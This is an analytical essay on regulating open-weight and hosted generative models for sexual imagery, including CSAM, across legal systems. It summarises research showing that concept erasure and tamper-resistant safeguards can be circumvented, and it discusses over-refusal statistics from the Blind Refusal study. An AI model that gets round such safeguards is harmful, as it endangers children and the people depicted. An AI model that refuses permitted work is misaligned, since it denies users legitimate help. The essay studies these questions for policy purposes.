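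Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the removal of images of children from training data in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models*. For legal and ethical reasons, they used pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. Existing detection methods could not find every child in a dataset. When only a small percentage of the images remained, a determined user needed just a few more attempts to get the picture than with an unfiltered model. Even after perfect filtering, further training could bring the concept back. The researchers concluded that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing children for legitimate purposes.

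The practical effect may be greater than "none", because extra work deters some people and the test assumed someone willing to do it. But the result favours removing sexual pictures rather than pictures of children. A general image model has many good uses that involve depicting children, such as illustrating a picture book, and fewer that require explicit sex. Removing sexual pictures also makes it harder to produce fake nudes of adults, which removing pictures of children would not do.

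### Safeguards that should survive modification

Developers can also try to remove a skill after training, or train the model so that the skill is hard to restore. Concept erasure, which adjusts a finished image model so that it no longer generates a chosen subject, is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested several erasure methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* and recovered "erased" subjects from every one without changing the weights. The methods apparently hid the subjects without deleting them.

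Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, they repeatedly simulated attempts to undo the safeguard and rewarded the model for resisting. The safeguard withstood hundreds of steps of further training meant to remove it, but the model lost some general knowledge. Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this safeguard and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack could defeat both, and warned that such tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

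The tamper-resistance experiments used language models and mostly concerned dangerous knowledge, so they give no failure rate for sexual images. But they suggest that a developer should not describe a safeguard as permanent just because it survived one team's attacks. For now, carefully filtering the data before training seems the best use of developers' effort, and later safeguards can add an extra obstacle.

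### Licences and download sites

A developer can still set conditions on how a model is used after release. The licence for the original Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors, or in any way that violates applicable national, state or local law. People who pass the model on have to keep these conditions. In a sense the licence applies every country's rules at once, but users have to find out what those rules are.

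A licence can also restrict rights by location. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that accept images grants no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, although they may use products that others build on the models. This applies a local rule to a downloadable model, but it works only on people who obey licences. It will stop a European company with lawyers, but not an anonymous user who is prepared to commit a crime.

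Download sites have more practical influence, because most people get models from a few of them. Hugging Face forbids sexual content that involves minors or was made without the consent of the person shown. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing new laws while under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, Maiberg (2025) reported in the 404 Media article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had moved more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. Civitai's ban still made the models harder to find, but one site's ban has a limited effect while another site accepts the same files.

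In July 2025 Civitai also blocked users in the UK, saying that it could not meet the demands of the Online Safety Act. Blocking a download is weaker than blocking a hosted generator, because a user has to get around the generator's block every time but needs to download a model file only once and can then run it offline. Someone can also download the file abroad and share it.

### What European law expects of an open release

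The EU's AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its requirements, but its bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material still apply to them. Those bans cover AI "systems", and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. A developer that publishes only weights could therefore argue that it has not supplied a system. The argument is much weaker if the download includes a working image tool.

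Recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, takes open-source release into account only in relation to corrections made after someone has bypassed a safeguard. If the bans do apply, a developer who cannot change existing copies presumably does not have to. The developer could instead publish a corrected version, warn the companies that use the old one and ask download sites to remove harmful variants.

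The recital makes no similar allowance for safeguards before release. A strict regulator could argue that a developer who cannot fix mistakes after release has to take more care beforehand. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a company could reduce its duties by choosing the form of release that is hardest to correct.

The developer must also plan for circumvention "without significant technical modification". A bundled filter that users can leave out probably fails this test. Ready-made variants, which fall between leaving out a filter and fully retraining the model, are harder to classify because they change the model a great deal but anyone can download and add one in a minute, with almost no skill. The developer doesn't have to plan for them if "significant" refers to the size of the change, but does if it refers to the user's effort, which would be a problem for almost every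 open image model. No court has yet decided which reading is correct.

Anyone who makes and publishes such a variant may also be a provider, particularly if it comes as part of a working tool. If so, they break the ban directly by publishing a variant intended for making fake nudes of real people, whatever the original developer did.

### Whom the British offences reach

Under the two tool offences in Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, liability depends on purpose and knowledge. The table shows how the offences probably apply to people who deal with model files.

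| Person | Nudification offence | Offence for abuse-image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general model | No, unless a reasonable person would consider that it made or supplied the model for intimate images | No |
| Person who adapts a model for such images | Yes, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use | Yes |
| Site that stores users' models | No, if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out | The same |
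| Person who only keeps a copy | No | Yes, unless they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was |

Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that ministers meant the nudification offence to cover "apps, websites, AI models, bots and more". A file that only reproduces a celebrity's face is harder to classify, since it can help create either an intimate image or a film poster. Because the test is what a reasonable person would think given all the circumstances, the file's description and sample pictures should be decisive. A file that looks criminal when advertised with nude samples may not look criminal when advertised with portraits.

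The protection for storage covers files from users who are not acting under the site's authority or control. It applies to a site like Hugging Face when it simply stores an upload. A site that also runs the uploaded model and sells the results probably cannot rely on this protection for that part of its business, because it is doing more than storing information. The rule also gives sites a reason not to search their own files, since they may learn things that oblige them to act but stay protected if they never look. Regulators should not let the rule discourage searches.

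In debates on the Act, Lord Clement-Jones objected that it "remains silent on general-purpose models" that users can manipulate into producing abuse images, as Parallel Parliament records. An amendment from Baroness Kidron would have required companies, including those not covered by the Online Safety Act, to assess this risk and reduce it within 14 days. Kidron argued that the Act's defence for authorised testers only gave companies permission to test, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Lord Davies, for the opposition, asked what standard would apply if companies assessed themselves, and what would happen if an assessment was superficial.

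The minister, Lord Hanson, asked Kidron to withdraw the amendment and pointed to government plans to bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act. Those plans don't solve the problem for open weights, because they concern internet services and a model running on someone's laptop isn't an internet service. The Act's chapter on child sexual abuse contains no duty to assess a general model before release.

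The IWF reports that no US federal law expressly bans tools for generating child sexual abuse images. It adds that the proposed revision of the EU's child sexual abuse directive would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed to produce such images. Like the British offence, the revision would leave general-purpose models to other rules.

### The case for open release

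Open weights let outside researchers examine a model and let hospitals or newspapers use one without sending confidential material to a foreign company. A Korean company can adapt a general model to Korean rules, such as Article 14-2, without waiting for a developer in California to do it. Writers can also use a model for lawful erotic fiction without asking a company for permission.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models and older technology. Stable Diffusion 1.5 will remain available, so another open model that is no better at making sexual images adds little risk. Hosted models such as Grok also cause harm.

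Marginal risk is the right measure for judging releases, but it does not favour every release. The new video models of 2025 let offenders make realistic fake sexual videos, which the older image models could not do. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that a small number of open video models became the main tools for making such videos, and that developers who release capable models without careful data selection or safeguards foreseeably contribute to the harm. Grok did great damage, but X could change it within weeks and a Dutch court could order its operators to stop. Neither remedy exists for a model that people have already downloaded to a hundred thousand computers.

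The argument for openness is therefore strong for language models and for image models trained without explicit material, but weak for realistic image or video models trained on large amounts of pornography and released with no safeguard beyond an optional filter. Most of the benefits of openness do not depend on releasing models of that kind.

### Dividing the duties

A developer can reasonably be held responsible for what it controls before release. It should remove abuse images from the training data, keep explicit pictures out of a general image or video model, and test the result as far as the law allows. It should also document what it filtered, so others know which safeguards are in the weights and which they must add. After release, it can publish corrections and report harmful variants to the sites that host them. These duties don't depend on the country, and they apply more to the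 private nude and the composite than to the other test requests.

It makes little sense to require the developer to build in Japanese law on drawings or the Korean bill on fictional people, because the model could not determine when to apply them and the law might change the following month. Whoever offers the model to the public can apply local law much better. A company that runs an open-weight image generator for customers in Seoul knows its market and can block users, check results with a classifier that applies a written policy, and update that policy when the law changes. The company should decide how to treat the invented adult, the drawing and the story under local law, and the lack of a filter in the original weights should not excuse it from adding one.

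Someone who adapts a model to make sexual images should take on the developer's duties for the adapted version, because the original developer didn't choose to make it and doesn't know about it. Sites that share models should remove, worldwide, any variants that sexualise real people, because blocking a file by country achieves little.

No refusal policy or filter binds a person who runs a modified model alone at home. Only the criminal law of the place where they live applies directly, and the police will rarely learn of an offence until the pictures leave the computer or the police seize the computer for another reason.

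## How refusal policies should vary

The operator of a hosted model can answer the same request differently in Seoul and San Francisco, but it must then decide whose rules to apply when laws differ. There are five main positions on this, and each is close to the view of some company or critic.

- Apply the strictest law everywhere. Yahoo did something like this when it banned most Nazi memorabilia from its auctions worldwide after the French order of 2000.
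- Follow the law where the user is. X announced this rule in January 2026 for generated images of real people in bikinis or underwear.
- Keep a global floor and add local rules. OpenAI's written policy works this way.
- Keep a floor, but add local rules only if they meet international human rights standards. The Oversight Board's recommendations point in this direction.
- Judge requests by the harm they would do, and treat the law as evidence of harm. Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave, contains a good deal of this, and *Blind Refusal* argues for something similar.

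### What the companies have written

All six developers in the table tell users to obey local law. OpenAI's wording comes from the October 2025 Model Spec. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, collected Google's and DeepSeek's wording in May and June 2025, so those companies may have changed it since.

| Developer | Fixed worldwide | What varies | Left unsaid |
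|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real" | Extra restrictions under "applicable local law" | Whether the law of the victim's country counts |
| Anthropic | No sexualising minors, "including in fictional settings" | "Applicable laws"; terms for some government customers | Which law applies when several conflict |
| Google | No "sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities" | Local law; exceptions for art, science and education | How it decides on exceptions |
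| Meta | No exploitation of children, under the rules for its Llama models | Local law; some licences exclude the EU | What it does about laws that violate human rights |
| xAI | No edits that put real people in revealing clothing, on X | At first, generated images of real people in such clothing | Which countries' laws it had in mind |
| DeepSeek | Nothing "hateful," "offensive," or "vulgar" | Local law | Whether China's speech rules cover users abroad |

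OpenAI ranks its rules by authority. The ban on sexual content involving minors is at the top level, where not even the company's own system messages can override it. The duty to obey local law is one level down, so national law can add restrictions but cannot lift the ban. A user in Japan who asks for a sexual drawing of a fictional schoolgirl therefore gets a refusal, even though Japan's child pornography law does not cover the drawing.

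The Spec's default against erotica has the same level of authority as the duty to obey the law. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, and the model should write one that is not explicit. This default is stricter than American or English law. OpenAI added that it was exploring ways to let adults generate erotica while still prohibiting sexual deepfakes. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* introduced principles for users under 18, so its policy now varies by age as well as by country.

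OpenAI's October 2025 Spec lets localisation override binding rules where the law requires it. In its February 2026 statement, OpenAI promised that localisation would not override those rules and did not mention the exception. The two positions may be equivalent, since obeying local law is itself a binding rule, but a government that wanted a change could reasonably ask which one applies.

The "Universal Usage Standards" in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* include a ban on breaking applicable laws. The policy also allows contracts that tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, so some rules depend on the customer. A revised version took effect on 12 November 2026 and kept the universal standards, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The table's clause on fictional minors comes from an excerpt on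 that site.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution lists generating child sexual abuse material among the few things its models must never do. It has them decide most other requests by weighing costs and benefits, with the rule of law as one of many considerations.

### Two hard cases

In 2021 Hungary banned giving people under 18 any content that promotes or portrays homosexuality or gender change. Russia has had a similar law since 2013 and extended it to adults in 2022. If a 15-year-old in Budapest asks a chatbot for a fairy tale in which a prince marries another prince, Hungarian law treats the story as a danger to children, even though nothing in it is sexual.

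Privately generating a photorealistic sexual image of an invented child is probably not an offence in Japan, though it could lead to a prison sentence in England or South Korea.

Hungarian law forbids the fairy tale, so a developer that writes it for a user in Budapest risks a penalty. Japanese law permits what the user in Osaka requested but does not require any company to produce it, so a developer can refuse without breaking the law.

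### The strictest law everywhere

A developer that applies the strictest law to every user does not need to know where its users are, so nobody can get around the policy with a VPN. A woman in Britain gets the same protection from a user in Dublin as from one in London. The policy is also cheap to run, which matters to a company with five employees and no legal department.

This policy would forbid too much. If each of 190 countries had an independent 1% chance of banning some harmless kind of picture or story, there would be about an 85% chance that at least one had banned it. Countries copy each other, so the bans are not independent and the true figure would be lower. Even so, China's existing obscenity law would rule out the erotic story about adults for everyone, and Russian law would rule out the fairy tale.

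It also gives the most restrictive government authority over people who cannot vote it out. A Canadian novelist would have to follow rules made in Moscow, and any government could censor the world's chatbots by passing a law. Something like this may already happen when a company's home country is restrictive. In the Oversight Board's test, which was run from Australia, all 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, though the Board could not establish the cause.

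Strict refusal policies do little harm when the request is for a sexual picture of a real person. This justifies a global minimum standard for such pictures, but it doesn't justify applying the strictest law to everything else.

### The law where the user is

Following the law of the country the user is in has more democratic legitimacy, because the user can usually vote for the legislature that made the law, or at least chose to travel there. It also limits the effects of a bad law to the place that adopted it. The Board describes geoblocking by social media companies as a less restrictive way to comply with laws that fall short of human rights standards, because the material stays available elsewhere.

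Looking only at the law that binds the user works fairly well for requests with no real victim, but it fails people abroad. A model that did this would make the private nude for the man in Dublin, even though the woman in the photograph lives in Seoul. It would also make the realistic image for the user in Osaka.

A company that checks only the user's criminal law could break the law that applies to its own product. The EU requires providers to guard against nude deepfakes made for private use, whether or not a user in Dublin commits a crime by making one. The best argument for checking only the user's criminal law is that legislatures should close any gaps in it, but the provider would still have to meet its own legal duties.

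The policy also requires accurate information about the law in every country the developer serves, which is a heavy burden for a small company. And it would withhold the fairy tale from the teenager in Budapest without anyone asking whether the Hungarian ban is defensible.

### A global floor with local additions

Most large developers have some form of global floor, a minimum set of refusals that applies in every country, and the hard part is deciding what to include. The best candidates are requests where complying would seriously harm someone other than the user, a mistake is hard to undo, and refusing does little harm to honest users. The private nude and the composite clearly qualify. Photorealistic sexual images of invented children should also be included, partly because they hinder investigations of real abuse.

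The drawing is a more doubtful case. OpenAI and Anthropic both include fictional minors in their bans, which gives them a simple rule that users cannot get around by calling a picture a cartoon. But Japan's parliament considered whether to cover manga and animation when it tightened its child pornography law in 2014, and left them out. Japanese artists may reasonably object to a few companies in California deciding otherwise.

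A company's refusal restricts an artist less than a criminal ban would, because the artist can still draw by hand or use another tool. This argument gets weaker as a few companies come to supply most of the tools, which is a good reason to keep the list of requests refused in every country short.

Even a sensible floor can block legitimate work. OpenAI's Model Spec lets models translate or summarise erotica that the user supplies, on the grounds that the user already has it. Its ban on sexual content involving minors has no such exception, although the Spec allows factual, non-graphic discussion, including survivors' accounts of abuse. A model would probably refuse to translate an explicit passage from a judgment for a court translator, even though the translation harms nobody and may help to convict an abuser. An operator could solve this with a separate, vetted service for courts.

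A developer also has to define the global floor by what the material contains, not by a statute's title. Hungary presents its law as child protection, so a company that put every "child protection" law on its global floor would refuse the fairy tale in every country.

This position would still allow the Hungarian ban to become a local rule. If operators enter every country's laws in a database and apply them, they will apply the unjust ones too.

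### The human rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. A government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction meets all three of these conditions. It must be set out in a law clear enough for people to know what it forbids. It must aim to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so a government should not use a broad ban where a narrower one would do.

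The Covenant binds states. For companies, the Board relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a business facing conflicting requirements should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights". Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also prefer this standard to the US First Amendment, because American law protects speech that many other democracies prohibit. They admit it is unclear how rules developed for public speech apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

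Hungary's law is an easy case under this test. In *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012), Russia had fined a woman under a regional law for displaying posters near a school that read "Homosexuality is normal". The UN Human Rights Committee found a violation of Article 19, read together with the Covenant's ban on discrimination. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), a publisher had put a warning label on a children's book of fairy tales that included stories about same-sex marriage. The European Court of Human Rights held that restricting children's access to such stories because of that content had no legitimate aim. A developer can therefore rely on these rulings instead of its own opinion of Hungarian politics.

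The test is less decisive for ordinary sexual material, because protecting public morals is a recognised aim. The UN committee has said governments must not base moral restrictions on a single tradition or discriminate. This rules out the ban on gay fairy tales but allows fairly strict laws on pornography. South Korea's ban on fake nudes of real people should pass, although its phrase "sexual desire or shame" is vague. The Korean bill on fictional people looks disproportionate, since it would punish even private pictures with no victim.

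Companies' own rules often fail the same test. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues checked eight developers' policies for rules on hate speech and disinformation. Seven had such rules, but none of the seven clearly stated their aim. Only Mistral, a French company, listed precisely which groups its hate speech rule protected. The analysis did not cover sexual material, but the same criticism seems fair there. A novelist can't tell from DeepSeek's ban on "vulgar" content whether a sex scene is allowed, and Google's broad exceptions aren't much help either.

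The think tank's ranking also shows why it is not enough to consider only freedom of expression. It placed Grok 4 first for "free-speech culture", with 65.2% of the available points, about two months before people began using Grok to digitally undress strangers in pictures on X. The ranking was based partly on 64 text prompts about political and social controversies, so it could not have measured that risk. Human rights law protects the privacy of the person in the picture as well as freedom of expression, and a policy has to satisfy both rights.

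The most serious objection is that a foreign company has no right to overrule an elected parliament. But Hungary accepted the Covenant, so a company that applies it is holding the country to its own promise. The argument is harder to make in China, which signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

If a company ignores a law that fails the test, it may face fines, a block on its whole service or the arrest of local staff. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine in 2010 by redirecting users to Hong Kong, and it lost most of its business in mainland China, a loss few companies will accept over a restriction on fairy tales.

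A company that stays can at least comply narrowly. In Hungary, it could apply the rule only to users it has good reason to think are both under 18 and in the country, read the ban as narrowly as the wording allows, explain the restriction, and challenge any order in court. It would still be enforcing an unjust rule, but the teenager's mother could get the story, and so could a teenager in Vienna.

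Small developers cannot assess the laws of 190 countries, but most serve only a few markets and could share published assessments. A university or an industry group could maintain these assessments far more cheaply than hundreds of companies working separately.

Screening written rules will not catch every restriction. The Board describes the refusals to criticise repressive governments in its test as possible "censorship-by-proxy", which can happen without any company adopting a local rule. It therefore recommends checking for absorbed restrictions at every stage, from the selection of training data to the finished product. For sexual material, a developer could compare refusals of equally detailed love stories about same-sex and opposite-sex couples.

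### Judging by harm

*Blind Refusal* (2026) criticises models for treating every rule as equally deserving of obedience. It describes four kinds of reason a rule might not deserve obedience: the authority is illegitimate, the rule is bad, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a good reason for an exception. The researchers tested 18 model configurations from seven families with requests for help based on these reasons, such as one from a journalist under authoritarian censorship.

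The models refused 75.4% of the requests that involved such rules. In 57.5% of cases they addressed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but they usually still declined to help. Failure to detect the problem therefore does not fully explain the refusals.

The fairy tale is a good example of the cases the paper covers, but most laws on sexual images are not. The researchers kept only cases in which a politically moderate, impartial person would see the injustice immediately, and reasonable people disagree about drawings or pornography. The requests they studied were also for help evading a rule. Writing a harmless story is different from teaching a teenager to get around a national filter, and a developer could allow the first without the second.

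The danger of judging by harm is that it gives a great deal of power to whoever does the judging. OpenAI says it publishes the Model Spec partly because control over AI should not be concentrated in a few hands. A company that obeyed only the laws it agreed with would concentrate that control considerably. Users would also learn to argue against the laws that block their requests. Someone who wants a fake nude of a politician can call the law against it censorship, and this argument might work on a model that assesses each law during the conversation.

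A company can reduce both problems by having its staff make the judgment in advance, publishing it, and giving substantial weight to the law. A statute is good evidence of harm when several legislatures have debated the issue, independently reached the same conclusion, and can identify an injured person. It is weaker evidence when one country has copied another's law, and weaker still when a court has found that the law had no legitimate aim.

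On that approach, the offences in England, South Korea, Texas and the Netherlands are strong evidence for refusing to make a nude deepfake for private use, even for users in countries that punish only distribution. The Hungarian law carries almost no weight. Legislatures are divided on drawings and there is little research on their effects, so the case for refusing them everywhere is much weaker than it is for realistic images.

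### The positions compared

The table assumes that refusal policies in every country cover, at a minimum, realistic sexual images of children and sexual images of real people without proof of their consent. "Varies" means the answer depends on the user's country.

| Request | Strictest law | User's law | Floor and local rules | Floor and screened local rules | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private nude | Refuse | Varies | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
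| Swimwear picture | Refuse | Varies | Refuse if sexualised; otherwise varies | Refuse if sexualised; otherwise varies | Refuse if sexualised |
| Invented adult | Refuse | Varies | Varies | Varies, with fewer bans | Allow |
| Composite | Refuse | Refuse almost everywhere | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Drawing | Refuse | Varies | Varies, unless the floor covers it | Varies, unless the floor covers it | Disputed |
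| Story about adults | Refuse | Varies | Varies | Varies, with fewer bans | Allow |
| Fairy tale for a minor in Hungary | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow, or comply narrowly | Allow |
| Realistic image of an invented child in Japan | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A floor with screened local rules gives the most defensible answers if the developer bases the floor on harm. It protects the woman in Seoul from the man in Dublin and leaves countries room to differ on pornography. It works least well for the drawing. A developer that sells mainly to illustrators in Japan might sensibly allow some drawings there, while a general chatbot used by many teenagers has better reasons to refuse them all.

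The swimwear picture shows why the wording of the minimum rule matters. A ban on "sexualised" edits requires someone to interpret poses and context. A free tool open to anyone should therefore probably refuse every edit that reveals more of a real person's body, with an exception for businesses that can show that the person consented.

### What a refusal should tell the user

The Oversight Board recommends a clear and specific notice whenever a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure has caused a refusal or influenced an answer. If the cause is a law, the notice should name the country and the restriction. OpenAI's promise to explain omissions made for legal reasons is weaker, because the explanation need not name the statute or the country.

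The promise also covers only restrictions that the law adds to the Spec's own limits. If ChatGPT declines to write an explicit story for a user in Seoul because of the Spec's default on erotica, the promise does not require a legal notice. That is reasonable, but the user may well assume that Korean law is to blame. A refusal should therefore make clear whether it comes from the company or from a government.

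When the service refuses to make the private nude, it could tell the user that it does not make sexual images of real people without their consent, in any country. It should not mention Article 14-2, because it would refuse even without that law. If South Korea passes the bill on fictional people and the service refuses to depict the invented adult because of it, the service should name that law, say that it believes the user is in South Korea, and offer a way to correct the location if it is wrong.

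Notices like this are feasible at scale. The Board had earlier recommended that Meta tell users whether a government request led to the removal of their posts, and Meta made the change in 2024 and published evidence that users received the notices. But unlike a removal request, which leaves a record, a refusal that comes from training may have no identifiable legal cause. In that case, the operator should call it a model refusal and not let the model invent a law to explain it.

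If a government persuades a developer to leave a subject out of the training data, the model may have little information about it and never refuse, so a notice may not reveal the government's influence. The Board therefore also wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests at every stage, including training, fine-tuning and reviews before release. It wants them to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that developers disclosed little about government requests to remove content or suspend accounts, though Google did best.

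People who reach a model through another company's app may get less information. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, businesses that build on its models to follow its transparency principles. A publisher whose writing tool refuses gay love stories might not know whether its own settings or the underlying model caused the refusal. The Board recommends that developers document their restrictions for business customers, for example in the model cards they publish with each release.

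Some refusals should give less detail. A user who asks for sexual images of children does not need to know which countries permit drawn ones, and OpenAI's Spec already forbids its models to suggest other ways of getting such material. A notice that names the law on homosexuality could expose the teenager in Budapest if a parent later reads the conversation, so the service should show the explanation once and leave it out of the saved history.
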